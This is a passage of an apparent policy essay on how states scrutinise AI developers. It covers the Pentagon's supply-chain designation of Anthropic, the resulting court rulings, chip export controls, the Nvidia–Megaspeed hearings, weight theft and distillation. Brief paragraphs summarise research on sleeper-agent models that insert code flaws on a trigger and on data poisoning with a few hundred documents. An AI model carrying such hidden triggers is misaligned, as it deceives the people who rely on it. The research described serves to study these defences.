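| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" an information-technology product |
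| With what result | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or the information on it |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing this risk, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Steps before exclusion | Consult procurement officials, and tell Congress which milder measures the Pentagon considered | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
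| Effect | The supplier cannot provide products for national security systems, even as a subcontractor | The agency can bar the supplier from its contracts and from subcontracts for its work |
| Review | Federal district courts | The D.C. Circuit only, on a petition within 60 days |

Much of the litigation depended on these differences in wording. "Adversary" suggests an enemy and "subvert" suggests bad faith, but "any person" and "manipulate" need not imply either.

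Neither law lets the Pentagon control the rest of a contractor's business. Read literally, Hegseth's announcement of 27 February ordered a company that builds radar for the air force to stop using Claude altogether, even for drafting job advertisements. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such an order. The law firm Wiley reports in *ICYMI* that the Justice Department told the California court that, under the 2010 designation, a contractor could still use Claude for commercial work. The contractor could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon forbade this by some other means.

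### From the announcements to the appeals

When President Trump announced the government-wide ban on 27 February, he gave agencies that relied on Anthropic's products, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and the ban on contractors.

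Emil Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, then wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, the next business day. Hegseth made determinations under both laws on 3 March, and Anthropic received letters about them the next day. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it did not receive the full determination under the 2018 law until 19 March.

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March, since only the D.C. Circuit could review the exclusion under the 2018 law. On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. It blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the 2010 designation, but left the Pentagon free to switch lawfully to another supplier. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, without asking for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to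 pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic to Anthropic, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. They did agree to hear the case quickly. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the ruling left one designation in force and the other not.

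The Pentagon reconsidered its decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed a second petition in case the reaffirmation counted as a new decision. The court joined the two petitions. Judge Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September.

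Neither ruling is necessarily final. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August judgment. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

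### The California judgment

Judge Lin decided the case without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts. For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not contest the deterrent effect, but argued that a quarrel over contract terms was not protected speech. Judge Lin disagreed because Amodei had been discussing how far the state should go in using AI.

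She based her finding of motive largely on officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Michael had written that the risk grew partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. Judge Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic's restrictions had applied for two years and nobody in the record had called them a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Her reasoning is convincing about the scale of the response, but less so about the loss of Pentagon work. Hegseth had already told officials in January to put the clause into every AI contract, so Anthropic might well have lost its military business even if it had kept quiet. It is much harder to believe that the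 housing finance regulator would also have stopped using Claude within hours, as it did.

Judge Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The designation damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, so officials owed it notice and a chance to reply before acting, unless the matter was truly urgent. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision of 18 August about Hesai, which the government had labelled a "Chinese military company".

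A chance to reply would have mattered, because Michael's assessment rested on a technical mistake. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, but the undisputed evidence was that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. A deployed model does not change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

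The government then changed its argument. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael still thought it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off. A week later he discussed only the danger that a future version might already be sabotaged when it arrived. There is some scientific basis for this fear. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 but inserted flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Pre-deployment tests might therefore miss a hidden flaw, and Judge Lin was perhaps too confident in them. But any developer could sabotage a model this way, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Anthropic differed from other developers only in that officials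 said they did not trust it.

Distrust was not enough under the 2010 law, which Judge Lin read as aimed at covert attacks. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them in public. In her view, a vendor does not become an adversary by asking questions or being stubborn about a contract.

Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He declared that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one, and he discussed none in his six letters to congressional committees. One obvious option was to cancel the contract, with the help Amodei had offered. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth used Michael's instead, so the official bargaining with Anthropic also judged whether the company was a threat.

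Judge Lin called the record "slim" and concluded that the security rationale was a pretext. She noted that Michael sent Amodei the "very close" message the day after the designation, and that by April officials were talking with Anthropic about using Mythos.

### The Defense Production Act threat

Judge Lin also cited Hegseth's threat on 24 February to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to put national defence orders ahead of other business. She reasoned that forcing Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions would have treated the company as essential to national security, which was inconsistent with a genuine fear that it was a saboteur.

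The threat is much more inconsistent with the Pentagon's claim about sabotage than with its claim about restrictions. An army that suspects a supplier of sabotaging its software would be foolish to force that supplier to deliver more of it. But if the army's complaint is that the supplier restricts a useful product, forcing it to drop the restrictions and buying from someone else would both make sense.

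It is doubtful that the act would have allowed such an order, because requiring a company to deliver an existing product sooner is different from requiring it to make a new version that it has refused to sell to anyone. Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic instead, so no court had to decide the question.

### "Manipulate" and "deny" in the D.C. Circuit

Anthropic argued before the D.C. Circuit that Congress wrote the 2018 law against hostile states and other bad actors, and that an American company with no ties to them could not be a supply-chain risk merely because of its contract terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) describes how Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, rejected this argument. CCIA, a technology trade association, had backed Anthropic in the case, but it quotes the opinion at length.

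The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive or secrecy, and the majority focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so it arranges how the product works, and Claude then declines to allow certain uses.

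The wording gives this reading some support. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" although it could have copied the narrower "adversary" from its 2010 wording, and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. But the placement of "maliciously" also counts against the majority. If every deliberate change to a product is manipulation, the law already covers a supplier who adds an unwanted function with good intentions, and the word "maliciously" has no effect.

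The majority found that the facts amply supported Hegseth's decision. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad. The judges thought this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed, and they gave "more deference" to the Pentagon's judgement because the question concerned national security.

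Some of these facts look weaker in Judge Lin's account. The refusals she discussed happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. The dispute about an operation was apparently a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software company that worked with the Pentagon. Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

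The majority's concern does not depend entirely on those incidents, though. Anthropic could not technically enforce its two contractual limits, but it trains Claude to respect broad values such as privacy and political freedom. A model trained that way might refuse an intelligence task that no contract forbids, and an officer could not be certain in advance whether it would. The Pentagon could reduce this uncertainty by testing the model on the intended tasks, which is a milder measure than exclusion.

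The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for advocating regulation of AI. It also held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by notifying Anthropic promptly after the exclusion and then letting it contest the decision.

The 2018 law allows that order of events only when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude, which makes the urgency hard to see. It could reply that it needed the time because it already depended on the model, and that the urgent task was to avoid depending on it more. But a few days' notice would hardly have increased that dependence.

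### Judge Henderson's dissent

At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson said she could see no "evidence of maliciousness" and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

In her dissent, she used the majority's methods of interpretation, along with the law's legislative history, to reach the opposite conclusion. She read the 2018 law as directed at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". On this view, each verb in the definition should be read in light of the others, so "manipulate", which ends a list that begins with "sabotage", means a similar kind of act.

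Her other main argument was that, under the majority's definition, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation once it is willing and able to enforce limits on its product that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. For example, a company might sell the army mapping software licensed only for training, with a built-in lock that prevents other uses. The company would meet the majority's definition because it controls how its product operates and declines to allow some uses, even though the army read the licence before signing it. Under Henderson's definition, the company would not be a supply-chain risk, and an army that disliked the licence should buy different software.

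The majority could answer that the definition is only one of several conditions, since Hegseth also had to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. These conditions could protect the mapping company, but only if courts examine the findings closely, and this panel deferred to the Pentagon. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic complains in its rehearing petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic is arguing its own case, but the phrase fairly describes the effect of combining a broad definition with deferential review.

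Henderson's reading has a practical drawback. An open restriction can hinder a mission as badly as a hidden one, and cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not remove Claude from products that the Pentagon buys from other companies. In the California case, the government made this point about subcontractors. Judge Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned it in his assessment, and that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors. The Pentagon can also add a term to each new contract that bars the supplier from relying on Claude. That would take more work than a designation, but it would not label anyone a security threat.

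Henderson's interpretation is more convincing than the majority's. A law about "supply chain risk" that lists sabotage and malicious functions is an unlikely source of a general power over licence terms, and Congress could have granted such a power more plainly. The majority's reading is still the law in the D.C. Circuit unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it.

### How both rulings can stand

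Each measure against Anthropic has its own legal status because the courts reviewed different decisions under different laws. Judge Lin had no power over the exclusion under the 2018 law. Appeals from her California district court go to the Ninth Circuit, not the D.C. Circuit, so the September ruling did not automatically overturn the August judgment.

| Measure | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use by all federal agencies | President Trump's announcement | Unlawful, according to the California court |
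| Ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Hegseth's announcement | Unlawful; the government conceded that it had no statutory basis |
| Exclusion from national security systems | 2010 law | Unlawful, according to the California court |
| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain | 2018 law | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while civilian agencies such as NASA may still use Claude. Anthropic won on more of the measures than it lost, but it lost on the one that matters most to its military business. It also avoided the broader damage from the full set of measures, which it had estimated would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company in alarm.

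The uncertainty still affects companies that are legally free to choose whether to use Claude. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. For a cautious contractor, dropping Claude everywhere may be cheaper than proving that it was never used in military work.

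The two rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. They differ partly because Judge Lin reviewed a package that included a government-wide ban and a boycott, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion that is easier to explain as a purchasing decision. But both courts had to decide whether officials acted because of what Anthropic said or because of what it refused to sign, and they gave different answers about decisions that Hegseth made on the same day. They also disagreed about whether the government could act first and give notice later. If the Ninth Circuit sided with Judge Lin while the D.C. Circuit's September ruling stood, the two appeals courts would conflict, which is a common reason for the Supreme Court to take a case.

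### Unreliable supplier or dangerous technology

The government based its case on reliability, not on the risk that Claude could help a terrorist make a pathogen or a gang attack a hospital. Michael complained that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto". In a later declaration, he said the company had told him the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to get an exception to its limits. A commander could reasonably object to having to make that call during an attack. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

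Thayer, who filed the only outside brief for the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, also bases his argument on reliability. He accepts that officials cannot end judicial review just by mentioning national security, but thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to what the Pentagon must be able to demand from a supplier its missions depend on.

The general argument for scrutiny concerns what a model can do in the hands of a customer or by itself, which is a different danger from a model failing an army that relies on it. Such a failure could still cause mass-scale harm. If Claude helped to run a missile defence and refused an instruction at the wrong moment, thousands of people might die. The more capable a model is, the more an army will rely on it, and the worse a failure will be. But the danger here comes from the missile and from the army's dependence on one product. Armies also depend more on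 radars and batteries as these improve, and nobody concludes from this that the state should examine how battery makers govern themselves.

The remedy also fits a concern about reliability better than a fear of the model itself. A government that feared the model would have wanted to test it and find out who else could use it. The designation left Anthropic free to sell Claude to the public and gave officials no new information about what its models could do. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it described as far more dangerous, and parts of the government wanted to use it.

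Both statutes are in any case poorly suited to preventing public disasters, because they protect the government's own systems. A model could design a virus for a private customer without disrupting any system the Pentagon had bought. The episode is therefore weak evidence for or against the five premises of the general argument. A badly justified exclusion has little bearing on whether a technical agency should see a developer's test results. The episode does illustrate how much power a broadly worded security law can give an official who is angry with a company.

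The D.C. Circuit's reading could work against the prevention of mass-scale harm. The majority's example of the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude was the model's refusal to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Nothing suggests that the Pentagon objected to that refusal. But if motive is irrelevant, the refusal is as much a "manipulation" as any other limit, and only an official's judgement about what national security requires keeps it from counting against the developer. If a legislature required developers to build in such safeguards, it would be wise to exempt those safeguards from the 2018 law.

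## Scrutiny of chips, cloud services and other suppliers

Premise 4 is that the chance of a disaster depends partly on a developer's suppliers. A developer can oversee some of them, such as contractors, whose work it can check and whom it can dismiss. Chip makers and cloud providers can instead watch the developers they supply, and may notice or turn away a customer the government has never heard of.

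| Supplier | How a failure could lead to mass-scale harm | Public powers that already reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and sellers | Enough chips reach a group that trains a dangerous model out of sight | US export licences |
| Cloud services and data centres | A provider unknowingly rents computing to such a group, or lets thieves reach a developer's model | US export licences, since November 2026 also for some remote access |
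| Data-labelling contractors | A worker plants examples that give a model a hidden fault, or leaks a developer's methods | Trade-secret, privacy and employment law |
| Makers of outside software | An attacker tampers with a program that developers use, and reaches their models through it | Computer-crime law; the EU's Cyber Resilience Act for commercial products |
| Investors | An investor uses its stake to obtain the technology or to press for a hasty release | Review of foreign investment, in the United States, Britain and elsewhere |

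Data-labelling contractors employ people to write and grade the examples that teach a model how to answer. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could give a language model a hidden fault, and that the number needed was nearly the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The fault only made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, and frontier models are much larger, but a saboteur might not need to control much of the data.

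Attackers have already used outside software to steal data. In December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package under the name of a component of PyTorch, a program widely used to train models. For five days it copied data from computers that installed PyTorch's test version.

A developer chooses its labelling firms and software suppliers, and can inspect what they deliver. The state can therefore make the developer responsible for vetting these suppliers and ask how it does so. Sending separate inspectors to every labelling firm would add little.

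### Counting chips

Chips are the easiest part of the AI supply chain for a state to monitor. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the chain have only one to three companies, whereas the goods that nuclear exporters control each have six to 59 manufacturers.

Chips are also physical objects, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 of them. An Nvidia H100 chip and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts. A building with 100,000 of these chips therefore needs 130 megawatts before cooling, roughly the average demand of 100,000 American homes, which is hard to hide from the power company.

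Chip counts are most reliable at the factory. Barnett thinks new production is considerably easier to track than chips that have already been sold, because smuggled chips may leave no formal records. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity in a registry, then tracking its chain of custody with random audits. An auditor could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late reply would suggest that a chip was being used for unreported work, but would not show what that work was.

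### Following a trained model

A model is much harder to monitor once it exists. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a memory card smaller than a postage stamp. A few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train. If a developer promises to delete a dangerous model, other governments may be unable to confirm that every copy is gone.

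Better methods also reduce the computing needed to train a model of given ability. The estimates Barnett cites range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 1,000 of the same chips in a little over four years at the slower rate, or in about 13 months at the faster one. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development, but the argument also matters to people who favour much weaker measures, because it implies that control over chips delays development by an unknown amount of time.

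### The US rule on remote access

Since November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or parent in China, wherever the company is located. It restated this requirement in May in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a Chinese developer could still train on restricted chips in Malaysia, for example, by renting them from their owner. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which the bureau concluded that export rules did not cover the supply of computing power over a network.

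A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to an overseas data centre knowing that it provides significant computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

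Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips would reach it. Running at two-fifths of their top speed, those chips would take about ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that bring a model under California's law. The threshold is therefore far below what a frontier developer needs, which makes evasion harder. To assemble 10,000 H200s without a licence, a Chinese company would have to rent from at least 14 data centres and train across them without linking them in the way the rule describes.

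Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. In those five countries, companies with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

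The November rule reduced the formal protection of model weights by removing an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had added that control in January 2025, but the government never enforced the framework, and the November rule also removed most of its other provisions.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

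A licence that depends on who rents the chips works only if the data centre knows its customers. The November rule therefore requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns and controls the companies they serve. A January rule on sales to China, published in the Federal Register (2026), requires buyers to screen customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must give the bureau lists of intended remote users in China and seven other places.

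In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report large training runs. A year later President Trump revoked the order behind the proposed reporting requirement. Customer checks resemble the ones banks make against money laundering, and criminals can evade both by hiding behind shell companies. The checks also don't reveal what a customer is computing.

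Cloud companies can sometimes spot danger in a model they host, as when Amazon reportedly alerted officials to the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. But a provider that read all its customers' work to look for danger would expose the secrets of hospitals and banks. Governments could more reasonably ask providers to identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a powerful model, and to report how much they use.

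### Nvidia, Megaspeed and the December hearings

US officials have been investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's chips, diverted some of them to China, which the company denies. Members of two House committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in private for 11 hours on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later.

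In his prepared statement for the first session, Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. By the end of the day he had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, quoted in Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026). Huang then told the senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of something he had long denied.

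Five days after the Senate hearing, news broke of a federal indictment accusing the head of a Chinese electronics company of conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026). Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege he did so on Megaspeed's behalf.

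| Claim | Who makes it | Standing on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers took some Nvidia chips to China | Huang, among others | Huang concedes it in general terms |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | US officials suspect it | Unproven; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| An executive conspired to divert servers for Megaspeed | Federal prosecutors | A charge, not a conviction |
| Nvidia's management was wilfully blind or incompetent | Senator Catherine Cortez Masto | An accusation; Huang says Nvidia follows export rules |

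Huang's concession does not show that Megaspeed was responsible. Senators also asked about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. As of 1 December, public records had established neither the suspected links nor illegal diversion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026).

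The testimony raises doubts about how closely Nvidia watched its customer. Huang said he learned of the government's investigation in 2024. Nvidia says it stopped sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after Commerce investigators asked for its sales records. But its general counsel, Tim Teter, said he ordered sales blocked in October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Republican majority's summary, *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). He also indicated that Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about the block. If so, Megaspeed might still have bought Nvidia's chips from one of them.

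The government's own conduct is in question too. Nvidia says it never received the formal letter the bureau uses to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular customer. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. According to the House summary, Teter also showed Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, the draft US conditions meant to restrict their H200 purchases, and passed their edits to the bureau's head.

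The case supports premise 4 to the extent that a seller and a government each held information the other needed. It also qualifies the claim that chips are easy to track, because a state can count them as they leave the factory and still lose track of them two sales later.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of its training without needing the chips that produced it. The best-known loss of weights was a leak in early 2023, when Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers and somebody posted the weights online within about a week. In October 2022, someone stole model weights from NovelAI, which sells AI story and image generators, and posted them online. A model from the French developer Mistral also leaked in January 2024, as its chief executive confirmed. Two thefts at larger developers apparently did not include weights. A hacker broke into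 OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. The unauthorised users of Mythos Preview reportedly gained access to the model, which is different from having a copy of its weights.

Belfield draws on the main proposed security standard, which the research organisation RAND published in 2024. It has five levels. A company at the third can probably stop criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders, while the fourth and fifth are meant to withstand increasingly determined attacks by the most capable states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level. Anthropic's stronger protections of May 2025 included limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Because model weights are large, such limits slow a theft and give a security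 team time to notice it. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but about nine days at ten megabits per second.

A developer has reason to guard its model weights, which are its most valuable property, but it would bear only part of the damage if a stolen model helped someone attack a power grid. A private company also cannot be expected to defeat a foreign intelligence service alone. Both points support a legal minimum for the security of model weights, with help from the state's security agencies at the higher security levels.

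### Copying by distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival can also do it without access to the weights, by sending a model millions of questions and training on the answers.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The accusation is against competitors and is based largely on Anthropic's own records. If the figures are right, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might also send, and this makes distillation difficult to stop.

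How far distillation spreads dangerous abilities depends on what the original model will answer. If its safeguards block questions about pathogens, a developer copying the model gets no answers about pathogens to train on. General programming skill, which is useful for hacking, is easier to copy. That developer may also leave out the safeguards. The risk of mass harm is therefore a reason to ask developers to detect large-scale copying and warn one another about it, while protecting their income from cheaper competitors is a matter for commercial law.

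### Foreign investors

In the United States, an interagency committee called CFIUS reviews foreign investments for threats to national security, and the president can block a deal. A 2018 law allows CFIUS to also review some minority stakes in companies with critical technology, if the investor gets a board seat or access to technical information. Britain requires buyers to notify the government before acquiring more than 25% of a company in certain fields, including AI.

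In 2023 CFIUS reportedly made a Saudi-backed fund sell its stake in Rain AI, an American chip start-up. Developers can also turn away investors themselves. When the bankrupt exchange FTX sold its shares in Anthropic in 2024, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers, and a company owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund bought the largest portion.

An investor could contribute to a disaster by passing the technology to a hostile state or by pressing managers to release a model too soon. The investor's nationality matters for the first risk but has almost no bearing on the second, because American funds can be just as impatient as foreign ones, and reviews of foreign investment do not cover them. A passive shareholder with no board seat or inside information poses little risk of either kind.

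Investment review also depends partly on export law. A foreign investor in a company may have to notify CFIUS if exporting the company's technology to that investor would require a licence. The November rule removed the export control on model weights, so it may have reduced the number of investments that require notice.

### Rivalry with China

Critics object, with plenty of evidence, that controls on suppliers serve competition with China more than safety. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, opened the Senate hearing by speaking of a race for AI and said that "losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The November rule is based on where a customer has its headquarters, not on how carefully it tests its models.

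The exceptions reflect alliances and commercial interests. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there licence-free access to advanced chips. In January it had opened the way for H200 sales to China itself, subject to a 25% tariff and a volume cap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. In a statement (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said these sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

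The goals of competing with China and preventing mass-scale harm overlap. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the hearing that nobody she had met wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States, and a hostile state's attack on American infrastructure would be mass-scale harm. Slowing Moonshot could also delay the next open model with strong hacking capabilities. But that delay would be a by-product of the controls, which would also slow a Chinese company that kept its models closed and tested them well.

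### Buyers who go elsewhere

Controls can also push buyers to other suppliers. In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He had an interest in blaming the controls, and the Chinese government had also discouraged purchases. Introl, which sells data-centre services, thinks the controls have so far widened America's lead in computing power.

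The objection is stronger in the long run, because chips are easy to track only while few companies make them. If bans help China build its own chip industry, the United States will have less power over the most capable Chinese developers and know less about what chips they own. Requiring suppliers to keep records and identify customers carries less of this risk, since honest buyers have little reason to switch suppliers to avoid paperwork.

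### Firms that gave no warning

If scrutiny is meant to prevent harm rather than to penalise alarming statements, Nvidia and the cloud companies shouldn't be exempt just because they never described their products as weapons. Companies that sell fertiliser don't claim to sell bombs either, but EU law makes them report suspicious purchases of certain chemicals within 24 hours, because they may see a bomber's preparations before the police do. The comparison supports a similarly modest duty for chip sellers, but not an examination of how Nvidia designs its chips or pays its staff.

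### Controls that would make sense without a rival

One way to separate the two justifications is to ask whether a control would still be worth having if every developer were American. A registry of advanced chips would be, because a reckless company in Texas could train a dangerous model as easily as one in Shenzhen. The same is true of minimum security for model weights and identity checks on anyone who rents enough computing power to train a powerful model. The mass-harm argument supports all three controls without proof that a disaster is near, because they require little more than record-keeping and basic security.

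Licences that depend on where a customer is headquartered, volume caps on sales to China and easier access for allies all fail this test. They may still be good policy, but the government has to justify them as defence or trade policy, not by citing a developer's warning about bioterrorism. That requires evidence that they slow a rival's armed forces enough to outweigh the losses to American companies and the encouragement to foreign ones.

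Safety justifies only part of investment review. Keeping a frontier model from a hostile state is a safety measure, and the review committee can pursue it by restricting investors' board seats and access to technical information. Blocking a passive investment because its profits would go to an unfriendly country requires a reason other than safety.

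## Rule-based and reactive scrutiny compared

A registry of everyone who buys advanced chips and a letter that cuts off one company might reduce the same danger. People who accept the case for scrutiny can still object to the letter, because the company could not have predicted it and its rivals are unaffected. Whether that objection is fair in a given case depends on what a measure must include to count as rule-based.

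### Eight requirements and four questions

In *The Morality of Law*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller told a story about King Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Among other mistakes, Rex decides each case as it comes, keeps his rules secret and applies them to past actions. Fuller concluded that rules should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, stable and possible to obey, and that officials should act as the rules say.

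Fuller's principles mostly concern the form of the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) also describes writers who care more about procedure. They hold that the state should not impose a serious loss on anyone without an impartial hearing, a chance to answer the evidence, and reasons for the decision. The idea that a remedy should be no larger than the danger comes instead from constitutional and administrative law, where many courts call it proportionality.

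Applied to AI developers, these ideas give eight requirements:

1. General terms: the rule describes a kind of company or model and names nobody.
2. Publication in advance: companies can read the rule before they decide what to build or release.
3. A stated trigger: the rule says which fact, such as a test result or an accident, allows the state to act.
4. Like treatment: every company that meets the trigger faces the same duties.
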